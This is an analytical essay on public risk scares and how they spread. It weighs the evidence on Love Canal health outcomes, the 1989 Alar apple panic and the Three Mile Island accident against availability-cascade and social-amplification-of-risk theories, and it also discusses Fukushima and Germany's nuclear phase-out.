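The best evidence on harm appeared after Kuran and Sunstein wrote. Between 1978 and 1982 the New York State Department of Health interviewed 6,181 current and former residents, or the parents of those who were children. In 1996 it began tracing them through official records. Gensburg and colleagues compared their deaths and cancers with the numbers expected from rates in New York State outside New York City, adjusting for age, sex and period. A ratio of 1.00 means the residents had as many deaths or cancers as expected, and the range given with each ratio shows the statistical uncertainty.

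| Outcome, 1979 to 1996 | Cases | Ratio to expected number | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All deaths | 725 | 1.04 | 0.96 to 1.12 |
| Deaths from heart attack | 126 | 1.39 | 1.16 to 1.66 |
| Deaths from accidents, suicide and other external causes | 62 | 1.41 | 1.08 to 1.81 |
| All cancers | 304 | 0.95 | 0.83 to 1.05 |
| Bladder cancer | 23 | 1.44 | 0.91 to 2.16 |
| Kidney cancer | 12 | 1.48 | 0.76 to 2.58 |

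The excess of deaths from heart attacks disappeared when Gensburg and colleagues compared residents with the rest of Niagara County, so it may reflect regional differences in health or in how doctors record deaths. The excess from external causes remained. They could not rule out an effect of the chemicals on the heart or nervous system, but they also mention the stress of the crisis, including the investigations and the relocation, as a possible cause. If stress was responsible, the alarm itself may have caused some of these deaths.

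The cancer study was limited to 5,052 people because the researchers could not reliably count cancers in those who had left the state. Residents potentially exposed as children had a much higher risk of bladder or kidney cancer than other residents, but that finding rests on two cases. Both studies missed people who had died before the interviews. Gensburg and colleagues estimate that the interviews reached about 95 percent of those who lived there in the 1970s but only 60 percent of those from the 1960s. The median age in 1996 was only 49, so many cancers may have appeared later. The studies are fairly good evidence against a large rise in total deaths or cancers among the people traced, but they cannot rule out a rise in a rare cancer.

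The birth records are less reassuring. Austin and colleagues identified 1,799 live births to 980 women between 1960 and 1996. Before the relocation, women living near the canal had a higher risk of premature birth than women in the rest of the state, a statistically significant difference. Birth defects were also more common than expected among boys born from 1983 to 1996. CHEJ's *Toxic Tuesdays* puts that excess at about 50 percent, but chance could explain it. Reason, drawing on the same follow-up, concludes that former residents were not especially prone to early death, cancer or birth defects. That conclusion is well supported for total deaths and cancers. The campaigners have a stronger case on premature births, although the mothers may have differed from other women in ways unrelated to the dump.

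### The cascade, the danger and Superfund

The alarm at Love Canal was probably in part a cascade. Neighbours influenced one another, and most lacked the knowledge to judge what the chemicals might do. They were also reacting to smells, test results and official warnings, so some of their alarm would have arisen without any imitation. People elsewhere in the country had little information except the news, which favours an informational cascade. But as with TWA Flight 800, Kuran and Sunstein do not separate imitation from independent reactions to the same news. The reputational part of the cascade is plausible but undocumented. Americans still ranked hazardous waste first among environmental problems in 1987, so the concern lasted, but the ranking does not show how it arose.

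The contamination was real, but the most frightening claims about its effects were wrong or unsupported. Moderate harm to pregnancies remains possible. The follow-up mostly tracks people after they moved away, so it doesn't show how they would have fared if they had stayed. Moving the families who lived closest to the dump was a defensible precaution in 1978, before the follow-up data existed. The second relocation is harder to defend because it followed a leaked study that was too weak to justify it.

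Superfund has to be judged on more than Love Canal. Critics can point to its cost, since Congress had allocated $13.6 billion by 1994. Kuran and Sunstein cite an analysis by the economist Kip Viscusi that calls the health risk from waste sites "almost negligible" beside more basic risks. They argue that campaigns and tax incentives for better diet and exercise could probably have saved tens of thousands of lives a year for much less money. This is a serious objection to the priority given to waste sites, but they don't show how they calculated the lives saved or estimate what the clean-ups achieved. Congress might not have spent the money on diet anyway. Some programme to find and contain abandoned dumps was reasonable whatever had happened at Love Canal, and the objections to Superfund apply mainly to its size.

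## Alar and the apple scare of 1989

Alar was the trade name of daminozide, a chemical growers sprayed on apple trees to keep the fruit on longer and make it look better. Kuran and Sunstein present it, like Love Canal, as a minor hazard that activists turned into a national panic. The case is easier to assess than Love Canal because the campaigners and the government both quantified the risk. The EPA registered Alar as a pesticide, but it regulated the growth of the fruit and did not kill pests, so Kuran and Sunstein's question of whether its substitutes work as well "against pests" is misplaced.

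### Two decades of animal tests

The main concern was UDMH (unsymmetrical dimethylhydrazine), which forms when Alar breaks down, especially when manufacturers heat apples to make juice or sauce. *Alar in Fruit* (Zeise, Painter and colleagues, 1991) traces the evidence back to 1967, when researchers noticed lung tumours in mice exposed to UDMH. Experiments in the early 1970s again found lung tumours in mice, along with blood vessel tumours. Regulators gave these early studies little weight because they predated the laboratory standards of 1979.

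In August 1985 the EPA classed daminozide as a probable human carcinogen and proposed to ban its use on fruit. Five months later it dropped the proposal, saying it could find no proof for its earlier claim, and told the manufacturer, Uniroyal, to run new tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Won't Forbid Use of Questioned Pesticide* (1986). The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) immediately threatened to sue.

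Part of the argument was about dose. Toxicologists give animals large doses because a weak effect would otherwise be hard to detect, but a dose that poisons the animals can give misleading results. The Los Angeles Times' *It's About Apples, and Growers' Attempt to Make Them Redder* describes Uniroyal's complaint that the mice had died at half their normal lifespan and seemed dehydrated. EPA auditors agreed that the dose had been too high but still concluded that the agency's scientists had probably underestimated how potent daminozide was.

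On 1 February 1989, with the new tests half finished, the EPA's acting head, John Moore, announced that the agency would propose a ban on Alar within three months but allow its use until July 1990, when the final results were due. He told reporters that the mouse studies showed "an inescapable and direct correlation" between exposure and life-threatening tumours, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989), although studies in rats had not found cancer. He did not think the data were strong enough to suspend Alar immediately.

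### The campaign and the panic

On 26 February the CBS programme 60 Minutes broadcast a segment on Alar in front of a picture of a red apple with a skull and crossbones. Its main source was NRDC's *Intolerable Risk* (1989), a study of children's exposure to 23 farm chemicals, which the programme had as an exclusive. The presenter, Ed Bradley, called Alar "the most potent cancer-causing agent in our food supply" and attributed this conclusion to scientific experts. According to NRDC's *All About Alar*, Alar and UDMH ranked highest on the group's list for cancer risk to children. But that list covered only 23 farm chemicals, a small part of what might cause cancer in food.

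The NRDC had hired the public relations firm Fenton Communications and planned for the story to spread well beyond one programme. Kuran and Sunstein quote the plan from Wildavsky's *But Is It True?*. The aim was to create "so many repetitions" of the message that ordinary shoppers could not avoid hearing it from many outlets within a short time. The story would then "achieve a life of its own" and go on influencing policy and shopping for months. This is almost exactly what an availability entrepreneur does. Newspapers, magazines and talk shows took up the story, and the actress Meryl Streep founded a group called Mothers and Others for Pesticide Limits.

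Shops removed apples from their shelves and many schools stopped serving them. Kuran and Sunstein mention a caller who asked whether to pour apple juice down the drain or take it to a toxic waste dump. Lawrie Mott, a scientist at the NRDC, had said that the group did not want to scare parents away from fruit and vegetables, and that avoiding apples alone would not protect children.

Growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months, and the Department of Agriculture set aside $15 million to buy surplus apples. Most of the fruit that people avoided had never been treated with Alar. The EPA first estimated that growers used it on 4 or 5 percent of apples, then raised the estimate to as much as 15 percent after a two-month investigation that followed the outcry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Agency Admits Underestimating Exposure to Cancer-Causing Chemical*. But shoppers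 could not easily tell which apples contained the chemical, and washing or peeling an apple did not remove it.

It is less clear how far this was a cascade. The plan shows that the NRDC wanted to persuade people through repetition, but many parents may have stopped buying apples because of the broadcast, regardless of what others did. School bans probably added to the alarm, since parents would reasonably take them as a sign of danger. As with Love Canal, Kuran and Sunstein do not separate the direct effect of the news from the effect of other people's reactions.

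The reputational part has even less support. Kuran and Sunstein argue that urging restraint became risky once children's lives seemed to be at stake, but they name no official who kept quiet, and many spoke up. Moore called food with legal residues safe for people of all ages before the NRDC had officially released its report. A spokesman for California's agriculture department called the group's figures "irresponsible fear-mongering". The Los Angeles Times' *Apples Safe, U.S. Says; to Return to L.A. School Menus* reports that federal agencies later declared apples safe and Los Angeles schools put them back on the menu.

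### What the NRDC claimed

Kuran and Sunstein write that the NRDC expected between 4,700 and 6,200 preschool children, or about one in every 4,200 exposed to Alar, to develop cancer by the age of six. But the Los Angeles Times' *Preschoolers Face 'Intolerable Risk' From Pesticides, Group Says* (1989), written when the report came out, says that between 5,500 and 6,200 children might get cancer "sometime in their lives" because of what they ate before the age of six. The broadcast also referred to cancer "over a lifetime".

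The mistake makes the NRDC's claim sound much less plausible than it was. Doctors would soon notice thousands of extra cancers in small children. But the same number spread over 70 years would be almost impossible to detect among the far larger number of cancers that people get anyway, so the lack of a visible epidemic would not be evidence against the NRDC's claim.

Kuran and Sunstein also attribute the figure to Alar alone, but the claim on 60 Minutes was that eight pesticides together would cause cancer in about one preschool child in 4,000. The Los Angeles Times reported a risk of one in 1,100 from Alar alone, but only for children who consumed large amounts of apple juice and apple sauce. Zeise and colleagues give the NRDC's average for preschoolers as close to one in 1,000. That is hard to reconcile with a lower average for all eight chemicals, so it was probably the figure for heavy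 consumers. The NRDC's average risk for Alar alone must have been somewhat lower than one in 4,200.

### How the estimates differ

If 5,500 cancers correspond to one child in 4,000, the NRDC was counting about 22 million children. The competing estimates then look like this:

| Estimate | Cancers per million children | Cancers among 22 million children |
|---|---|---|
| NRDC, 1 in 4,200 (eight pesticides) | 238 | about 5,200 |
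| EPA at first, 1 in 111,000 | 9 | about 200 |
| EPA later, 1 in 250,000 | 4 | about 90 |

The NRDC's figure is about 26 times the EPA's first one. Even the EPA's later figure is four times the federal safety threshold of one in a million that the Los Angeles Times cites. The EPA could therefore think that the NRDC had greatly exaggerated the risk and still want to take Alar off the market.

Analysts estimate the extra lifetime risk of cancer from a chemical as roughly its potency multiplied by the average daily dose. They infer the potency from how many more tumours appear in animals at a given dose. To find a child's dose, they multiply the amount of UDMH in each food by the amount the child eats and divide by the child's weight. Small children get a larger dose than adults from the same diet because they weigh less, and they also drink a lot of apple juice. If the exposure lasts for the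 first six years of a 70-year life, the daily dose averaged over the whole life is about 9 percent of the childhood dose.

Much of the disagreement was about potency. The NRDC used a value that the EPA itself had published in 1987, based on one of the early mouse studies. By 1989 the agency had interim results from the new tests. Zeise and colleagues list several other assumptions behind the gap:

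- whether a dose in early childhood is more dangerous than the same dose later, in which case averaging it over a lifetime understates the risk
- how much UDMH comes from the Alar on the fruit
- whether to calculate the risk for all children or for those who consume the most apple products
- which value to choose from the range of potencies that fit the data
- how to correct for animal studies that end early, before some tumours would have appeared

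The last of these choices can change the estimate a great deal. If the risk of a tumour rises with the cube of age, a study that stops halfway through the animals' lives will show only an eighth of the effect, so an analyst who corrects for this will multiply the potency by eight. The effects of all these choices multiply together, so a threefold disagreement on each of three would produce a 27-fold difference in the final estimate, about the size of the gap between the NRDC's figure and the EPA's first one.

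Zeise and colleagues conclude that some plausible estimates, based on cautious but reasonable assumptions, were higher than both the NRDC's and the EPA's. The EPA's later figure still deserves more weight than one based on an early mouse study, but it was also an estimate, so it does not prove that the NRDC was wrong by a factor of sixty. The EPA's own numbers varied too. Elsewhere it put the risk to the general population from UDMH at fifty times the acceptable level, or about one in 20,000 if the threshold was one in a million. That figure may cover a lifetime of eating apples instead of a few years of childhood.

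### Whether the science was solid

Critics of the scare point to the longer animal studies that followed the EPA's retreat in 1986. According to the American Council on Science and Health (2009), none of them found more cancer in mice or rats given Alar, even at very high doses, and UDMH did not cause cancer in rats. But one study found more lung tumours in female mice. EPA's *R.E.D. Facts Daminozide* (1993), however, describes some increase in tumours in mice given daminozide, and lung and blood-vessel tumours in mice given UDMH, with a slight increase in liver tumours in rats. The agency still classed both chemicals as probable human carcinogens.

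Some prominent scientists sided with the NRDC. David Rall directed the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences until 1990, and Philip Landrigan chaired a National Academy of Sciences committee on pesticides in children's diets. In a 1998 Washington Post article, which Kuran and Sunstein cite in a footnote, they argued that the case against Alar "was based on solid science". Rall also signed the introductory letter to the Environmental Working Group's *Pesticide Industry Propaganda*, which defends animal tests as valid predictors of human cancer.

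Rall and Landrigan had a good case that UDMH was a hazard, but that does not establish how many children it would have harmed at the doses found in apple juice. A toxicologist in University of Washington Magazine's *Risky business* estimated that juice from treated apples was about as dangerous as chlorinated tap water. A carcinogen can pose only a small risk at the amounts people consume, so Rall and Landrigan could be right about UDMH even if the panic was out of proportion.

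### The growers' suit against CBS

In November 1990 eleven Washington growers sued CBS, the NRDC and Fenton Communications on behalf of about 4,700 others. Their main claim was product disparagement, which required them to prove that the damaging statements were false. A federal judge dismissed the claims against the NRDC and Fenton in 1992 and ruled for CBS in 1993. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the ruling for CBS in *Auvil v. CBS 60 Minutes* (1995).

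The growers showed that nobody had studied whether eating Alar gave people cancer. The judges replied that animal tests are a legitimate way to assess the risk to humans, and that the growers had not challenged the tests themselves. The growers also argued that the broadcast as a whole conveyed a false message, whether or not each statement was accurate. The judges declined to consider that argument, partly because broadcasters could not predict what overall message a jury might find in a programme.

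*How 'Bout Them Apples?* (Wiles, Cook and colleagues, 1999), an Environmental Working Group report, cites the growers' loss in court while arguing that the NRDC and CBS were right on the science. But the growers lost because they could not prove the broadcast false, which does not show that it was true. A greatly exaggerated estimate could survive the same legal challenge if the evidence was too uncertain to refute it.

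### What the campaign changed

The campaign probably did not determine whether Alar would be banned. The EPA had announced its plan for a ban more than three weeks before the broadcast, based on animal tests it had ordered. A ban was not certain, since the agency had abandoned a similar proposal in 1986, but the new mouse results made it less likely to do so again.

The campaign probably brought the end of Alar forward by one or two years, or longer if Uniroyal would otherwise have fought a ban. In February the EPA intended to allow Alar until July 1990, and by May it expected a ban to take at least another 18 months. Apple growers, desperate to win back customers, asked Uniroyal to withdraw the product. A company vice president at first refused, calling the request "truly remarkable". Uniroyal stopped selling Alar for food crops in June 1989, and EPA's *Daminozide (Alar) Pesticide Canceled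 for Food Uses* (1989) records that the company later asked the agency to cancel those uses, and the agency agreed in November. Kuran and Sunstein think Uniroyal wanted to avoid the expense of fighting the EPA, but the collapse in apple sales gave it another strong reason to withdraw Alar.

The value of removing Alar sooner depends on whose estimate we use. If the EPA's lowest figure refers to exposure over the first six years of life, another year of Alar would eventually have caused about 15 cancers among the country's preschoolers. The NRDC's figure would imply nearly 900, but it covers eight pesticides, including Alar. Preventing several hundred cancers might justify the disruption, but preventing 15 would be a modest benefit compared with losses of over $100 million and the harm to children who ate less fruit. On the EPA's figures, the panic was a wasteful way to speed up a reasonable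 decision.

Wiles and colleagues also credit the scare with wider reforms, including a government programme that in 1991 began testing the foods children eat most for pesticides. But some of the work was under way before the NRDC released its report. The EPA had already asked the National Academy of Sciences to study whether children were more sensitive to pesticides.

### Alar as a cautionary tale

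Critics of regulation came to use Alar as a standard example of a groundless scare. In 1991 an editorial in the journal Science blamed the scare on a "clearly dubious report" by a special interest group and on the journalists who had promoted it without checking. The American Council on Science and Health was still retelling the story 20 years after the broadcast. Farm groups responded to the growers' lawsuit by campaigning for state laws against disparaging food. When a beef company sued ABC News in 2012, Food Safety News' *Alar Case Is Precedent for BPI v. ABC* (2012) called the growers' suit the most important earlier case of its kind.

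Popular versions of the story on both sides leave out inconvenient facts. Kuran and Sunstein say that the EPA "joined the alarmist bandwagon" after the scare, but don't mention that before the broadcast the agency had already announced its plan to ban Alar. Wiles and colleagues write that the government banned Alar two years after the broadcast, although Uniroyal had given up Alar's food uses within nine months.

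The story itself now triggers the availability heuristic. Someone who hears a new warning about food may think of Alar and assume that this one is groundless too, just as a parent in 1989 might have thought of cancer on seeing an apple. We can't judge from one memorable case how often such warnings are wrong. We would also need to count the warnings that proved correct, including those that people have forgotten because nobody panicked.

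## Nuclear power and the social amplification of risk

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant became a national scare without the help of campaigners, unlike Love Canal and Alar. It probably killed nobody, but Kasperson and colleagues count it among the most costly accidents for society in American history. They developed SARF to explain why events that experts consider minor sometimes have such large effects, and why the public largely ignores some serious hazards. Nevada's Nuclear Waste Project Office helped pay for the research while the state was fighting a federal plan to bury nuclear waste there. Nevada had an interest in showing that a waste site could do harm through fear alone, but that is no argument against the framework.

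### How the framework works

SARF borrows its central metaphor from communications theory, in which a source sends out signals and each transmitter strengthens some, weakens others, adds or drops a few, and passes on a new message. In SARF, the process usually begins with a risk event, such as an accident, a leak or a report that people have been exposed to a hazard. SARF calls the people and institutions that pass the signal on "amplification stations". It uses "amplification" to mean weakening, or attenuation, as well as strengthening.

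A station notices only a fraction of the information that reaches it. It interprets what it notices, often with mental shortcuts such as the availability heuristic, and judges it by its own values. People also check their interpretation with friends or colleagues before deciding whether to act. A newspaper can alter the signal twice, first when it interprets a report and again when it rewrites the report for readers.

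The filtering can start with the scientists. In 1984 the Environmental Protection Agency was assessing EDB, a chemical used to fumigate soil and grain. Americans were very worried about contaminated food and groundwater, so the agency concentrated on those two routes of exposure, although it knew leaded petrol was also a significant source. Politicians, journalists and the public therefore heard from the start about the cancer risks of EDB in food and water, but not in the air.

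People's responses to a risk have their own consequences, such as lost sales and higher insurance costs, which Kasperson and colleagues call secondary impacts. Other people then react to those impacts, so the effects can spread further. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, worldwide consumption of the cheese fell by more than 25 percent, regardless of who had made it. Rival French producers had at first expected to benefit.

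### Three Mile Island

The Three Mile Island accident began at 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979 in the second reactor of the plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. *Three Mile Island and the Exaggerated Risk of Nuclear Power*, an opinion piece that plays down the danger, describes what happened. A fault in the secondary cooling circuit made the reactor's primary coolant heat up, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve then failed to close, and the instruments did not alert the operators. The core overheated and was badly damaged, and a small amount of radioactive gas escaped later that day.

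Few people outside the plant experienced the accident directly, since nobody can see or smell radiation. They depended on the company, the regulators and the press, who were also unsure what was happening. On the third day, a helicopter crew measured 1,200 millirems an hour directly above a vent at the plant. Officials at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in Washington had just calculated the same figure for people on the ground, and they took the reading as confirmation. According to the presidential commission that investigated the accident, the officials recommended an evacuation because of this coincidence. The reading was accurate, but it became much more alarming because officials misunderstood where it had been taken.

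The governor, Richard Thornburgh, advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave. About 140,000 people left the area, far more than he had advised to go. Reports followed that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor could explode within two days, blow off the reactor's head and release radioactive material. Engineers soon worked out that the reactor contained too little oxygen for such an explosion, but by then the story had spread worldwide. The regulators later estimated that the average dose to the two million people in the area was smaller than that from a chest X-ray. The presidential commission concluded that the main effect on health was mental stress.

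The accident's effects reached well beyond Pennsylvania. Among them, Kasperson and colleagues list the near ruin of the company that owned the plant, stricter regulation, reduced operation of reactors worldwide and stronger opposition to nuclear power. They add that operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, even though shutdown and restart are by far the riskiest phases of operation. Public concern may therefore have slightly increased the physical risk that the checks were meant to reduce.

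They also suggest that the accident may have made people more worried about other complex technologies, such as chemical manufacturing and genetic engineering, but they offer no evidence for this. *The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022) provides better support for such a ripple from a later case. It describes workshops where members of the British public discussed machines and other methods for removing carbon dioxide from the air. Participants distrusted assurances about these methods because they felt experts had misled them about the safety of fracking.

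### What makes a message alarming

When people lack direct experience of a hazard, Kasperson and colleagues expect four features of the information to affect how strongly they respond.

- **Volume** is the amount of information, whatever its content. Repeated stories draw attention to one hazard and away from others, and they remind people of earlier accidents.
- **Dispute** is the extent to which people whom the public finds credible disagree about the facts. Disagreement among experts can suggest that nobody really understands the hazard.
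- **Dramatisation** is the use of vivid or sensational material, such as the talk of an exploding reactor or the headline "Thousands Dead!" after the Chernobyl accident of 1986.
- **Symbolic connotations** are the associations that words and images carry. Nuclear energy may bring to mind a mushroom cloud, while solar power suggests warmth.

If the amount of coverage matters in itself, even balanced coverage can cause alarm, because reassuring statements may not cancel out frightening ones. The physicist Alvin Weinberg observed that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them. Research on genetically modified food partly supports his claim. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* describes a study by Frewer, Miles and Marsh in which people considered the food riskier when media coverage of its dangers increased. They seemed to see less risk as coverage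 declined, but they still saw fewer benefits at least a year later.

Experiments can show more directly how a message changes as people pass it on. Moussaïd and colleagues passed information about a controversial subject along chains of ten people, and the messages became shorter, less accurate and less alike. Jagiello and Hills (2018) started similar chains with balanced information and found that the messages became more negative, especially when the subject was one people dread. Showing participants the original information again did not remove the bias. These experiments support SARF's claim that transmission alters a message, though the chains were made up of strangers and included no editors, regulators or campaigners.

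### An accident as a signal

The psychologist Paul Slovic, one of SARF's creators, argued that the public reaction to an accident depends partly on its "signal value", or what it seems to reveal about the future. A train crash that kills many people may cause little alarm beyond the victims' families and friends, because people understand how trains crash, but a small reactor accident may cause great concern if people take it to mean that the experts do not understand or control the technology.

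Events other than accidents can also be signals. Kasperson and colleagues suggest that when regulators or company officials resign for reasons of conscience, people may conclude that those in charge are hiding the risks. A scientific dispute over a health study may lead people to think that the experts do not understand the hazard. Even a comparison meant to reassure people can backfire. Residents who are told that drinking their contaminated water is safer than other things they do may decide that the officials do not care about them.

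The alarm after Three Mile Island was partly a reasonable response to what the accident signaled about the likelihood of a worse one. The Reactor Safety Study, a federal assessment published in 1975, had estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. American commercial reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years by 1979, so by that estimate the chance of a meltdown by then was about 1 in 40. Investigators later found that about half the Three Mile Island core had melted. One accident cannot establish a new rate, but anyone who had trusted the official estimate had good reason to doubt it. The presidential commission also found serious faults in how the company trained its operators and how the regulators worked. A count of deaths does not include this evidence about future risk.

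### Attenuation and hidden hazards

Attenuation often does no harm. People hear about far more risks than they could act on, and they can cope only by ignoring most of them. Attenuation becomes dangerous when a serious hazard gets too little attention. One example Kasperson and colleagues gave in 1988 was aflatoxins, highly carcinogenic substances produced by mould, which occur in peanut butter but caused little concern.

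Jeanne and Roger Kasperson's 1991 essay *Hidden Hazards* explored why some hazards escape notice. Some build up slowly over large areas. Others fall mainly on poor or remote communities with little access to the press or government, and some are side effects of activities that a society prizes. The shrinking of the Aral Sea in Soviet Central Asia, which the Kaspersons studied in later work on endangered regions, has all these features. From the 1960s, planners diverted its rivers to irrigate cotton, a project the state considered a great success. The sea had lost about 40 percent of its area by 1989, and winds carried salt and farm chemicals from the exposed seabed to villages far from Moscow. No single day's events were dramatic enough to make the news, and Soviet censorship also limited what the public learned.

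The American opioid crisis is a more recent example. Kasperson and colleagues (2022) describe a study by Cantor and colleagues, who found that the public response stayed muted before 2011 even as the warning signs grew stronger, which allowed the problem to become a national emergency. Cantor and colleagues also concluded that SARF pays too little attention to economic incentives. Companies were making money from the drugs, so the way people process information doesn't fully explain the silence.

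### The test on 128 hazard events

The researchers who developed SARF tried to test it with a database of 128 hazard events, most of them from the previous ten years. For each event they recorded the physical consequences, counted press stories in a news database, asked lay people how they perceived the risk, and had experts judge the social and economic impacts. They then compared these measures to see whether the impacts depended only on the physical harm or also on coverage and perception.

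*Social amplification of risk*, an early report on the project from 1989, concludes that social processes substantially shape the impacts of an event, but in ways systematically related to the characteristics of the risk. In fuller results from 1992, Renn, Burns and colleagues found that press coverage was roughly proportional to the physical consequences, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that journalists magnify trivial events at random. The number of people exposed to a hazard influenced public perceptions and willingness to act more than the number killed or injured. People were also more concerned when they blamed incompetent management.

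Three Mile Island fits this pattern, since it exposed many people to a small dose of radiation and revealed bad management. The pattern also suggests that the public is fairly sensible, because the number of people an accident could have harmed and the competence of those in charge both bear on the chance of a worse one.

The study compared events after they had happened, when people rating a famous accident already knew how society had reacted to it. High concern and heavy coverage may each increase the other, and a correlation cannot separate these effects. The list of events also left out hazards such as radon, which cause deaths every year without any event to report, so the study tests amplification better than attenuation. The follow-up case studies, mostly of radiation incidents, found that heavy media coverage did not always lead to public alarm or wider impacts, which counts against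 a simple theory that the media are to blame.

### How much amplification explains of nuclear power's decline

American utilities largely stopped ordering reactors before the accident. According to the US Energy Information Administration, orders peaked at about 40 in 1973, then fell to four in 1975 and two in 1978. By the end of 1978, utilities had also cancelled dozens of earlier orders. Demand for electricity had grown much more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis than utilities had expected. High interest rates also made it expensive to borrow for projects that took a decade.

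Construction costs were also rising fast. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) examines American reactors that were begun between 1967 and 1972 and finished before Three Mile Island. Adjusted for inflation and excluding interest, costs nearly tripled between the earliest and the latest of these projects. The accident therefore cannot have caused the collapse in orders or the first large rise in costs.

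It is harder to say the same of amplification in general, because public opposition also began before 1979. Safety and environmental rules caused part of the rise in costs, and campaigners had pressed for some of those rules. People also already feared a nuclear catastrophe. In a 1970s survey, almost 40 percent of respondents expected nuclear power to cause more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were a disastrous one. The Reactor Safety Study estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 immediate deaths and had about a one in two million chance of happening in a given year. But it also projected tens of thousands of later cancer deaths from such an accident, so the respondents' figure may have been less extreme than it looks. If they were wrong, it was probably mainly about how likely such an accident was.

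Amplification better explains what happened to some plants already under construction. After Three Mile Island, the federal government required emergency plans for the area around each reactor. On Long Island, Suffolk County decided in 1983 that no evacuation plan for the Shoreham plant could work and refused to take part in one. The plant cost more than $5 billion and closed without operating commercially. This is the kind of ripple SARF describes, although the county also had a fair point about the difficulty of evacuating a long, crowded island.

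In a 1994 review of three decades of surveys, Rosa and Dunlap found that American support for building more reactors was already weakening in the 1970s. It dropped after Three Mile Island and recovered only partly, and from the early 1980s most people opposed new plants. The accident probably hastened a decline that had already begun. Even strong public support might not have revived reactor orders, because utilities depend more on customers and capital than on public opinion.

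The strength of the signal an accident sends may also depend on what people already believe when the news arrives. *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (Gamson and Modigliani, 1989) compared news reports, cartoons and opinion columns over several decades. In 1966 the Fermi reactor near Detroit suffered a partial meltdown, but it attracted little attention. Journalists then almost always presented nuclear power as progress, and there was no familiar alternative that fit the accident. By 1979 there were several, including the idea that the technology had escaped its makers' control. The same kind of event could therefore send a much stronger signal than it had in 1966. Gamson and Modigliani did not attribute public opinion to coverage alone, since people also draw on conversation and their own experience.

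Rothman and Lichter (1987) put more of the responsibility on journalists. They compared the views of scientists, journalists and other influential groups in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy*. Most energy specialists considered nuclear power safe, but journalists were much more sceptical, and news coverage reflected the journalists' doubts more than the specialists' confidence. Rothman and Lichter linked these doubts to political ideology. Their results are good evidence that readers got a misleading picture of expert opinion, but do not prove that the experts were right, since many nuclear specialists had chosen their careers because they believed in the technology, and some depended on it for a living.

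### Fukushima and the German exit

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami killed nearly 20,000 people in Japan and caused meltdowns in three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The Japanese government has attributed one death, from lung cancer, to radiation. But more than 2,000 evacuees in Fukushima prefecture, many of them elderly, died from causes such as exhaustion and interrupted medical care. Some evacuation was prudent while the reactors were out of control, so we cannot blame all these deaths on overreaction.

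Japan then closed its other reactors for safety reviews and imported more fossil fuel, which raised electricity prices. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) estimated how much less electricity people used as a result and how many more died in cold weather. They estimated about 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in the cities they studied, which had 28 percent of the population. If the effect was similar elsewhere, the national total would be around 4,600. These figures come from statistical models, and nobody could identify the individuals who died for this reason. Nor do the figures show that Japan should have kept every reactor running, because the tsunami had just exposed a real weakness in coastal plants.

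After the Fukushima accident, Angela Merkel's government closed eight of Germany's reactors and set 2022 as the deadline for closing the rest, although Germany does not face tsunamis like the one that struck Fukushima. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019) used hourly electricity market data to estimate what would have happened without the phase-out. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power, and that the additional air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. On their estimates, the benefit of avoiding nuclear accidents and waste was much smaller than the cost of the phase-out. The result assumes that Germany would have built just as much wind and solar power if it had kept its reactors, but German supporters of the phase-out often argue that it helped renewable energy politically.

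Fukushima triggered this decision but was not its only cause. An earlier government had passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002, and Merkel had extended the reactors' lives only a few months before the accident. Many Germans already opposed her policy. In discussing trust, the 2022 review by Kasperson and colleagues describes how Bearth and Siegrist (2021), in *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework*, used Fukushima to explore whether people had lost faith in the competence of nuclear operators, with effects that may have reached Germany. It is correct to distrust an incompetent operator, and Bearth and Siegrist question whether more trust is always better. They also do not accept that public trust is in a general "death spiral".

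### The recovery of support

Accidents have not left nuclear power with a permanent stigma in the United States. Gallup found that 57 percent of Americans favoured nuclear energy both just before Fukushima and a year after. Support fell to 44 percent in 2016, when petrol was cheap and there had been no recent accident to explain the change, and rose to 61 percent in 2025. In Germany, 59 percent of respondents in a poll for the broadcaster ARD opposed closing the last three reactors in April 2023, soon after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had driven up energy prices.

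Governments and companies have begun to reverse some closures. Japan had restarted 14 reactors by the end of 2024. In 2025, American regulators cleared the Palisades plant in Michigan to return to operating status, three years after it shut. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island closed in 2019 because it could not compete with cheap gas. In 2024 its owner, Constellation, announced plans to restart it and sell the power to Microsoft.

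These changes suggest that people weigh the risk of nuclear power against their need for energy, and that their views can shift when that need changes. SARF can accommodate this, because its creators never claimed that signals last forever. But it was designed to follow what happens to information about a hazard, and much of the recent change seems to come from information about energy prices, climate change and the demand for electricity. Ram and Webler, whose research on offshore wind appears in the 2022 review, point out that people can also amplify or attenuate a technology's benefits, which few earlier studies had considered.

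### Objections to the framework

The word "amplification" seems to assume that there was a true signal. The social scientist Steve Rayner objected in 1988, in the same journal issue that introduced SARF, that it treats the experts' assessment as correct and everyone else's as a distortion of it. The James Hutton Institute, a Scottish research organisation, makes the related criticism that it is often unclear whether the coverage or the risk itself is being amplified. HSE (2001), a report for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, criticises the picture of the public as a passive audience, because people in its research combined news reports with personal experience and local knowledge. It concludes that SARF is useful for raising questions but does not fully explain the effects of varied media.

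SARF's creators have denied since 1988 that they assume a true risk. In a 2003 review of the first 15 years of research, they replied that the framework covers weakened as well as strengthened signals and does not treat people as passive receivers. The 2022 review endorses Busby and Duckett's proposal to study how groups respond to each other's views of a risk, setting aside whose view is correct.

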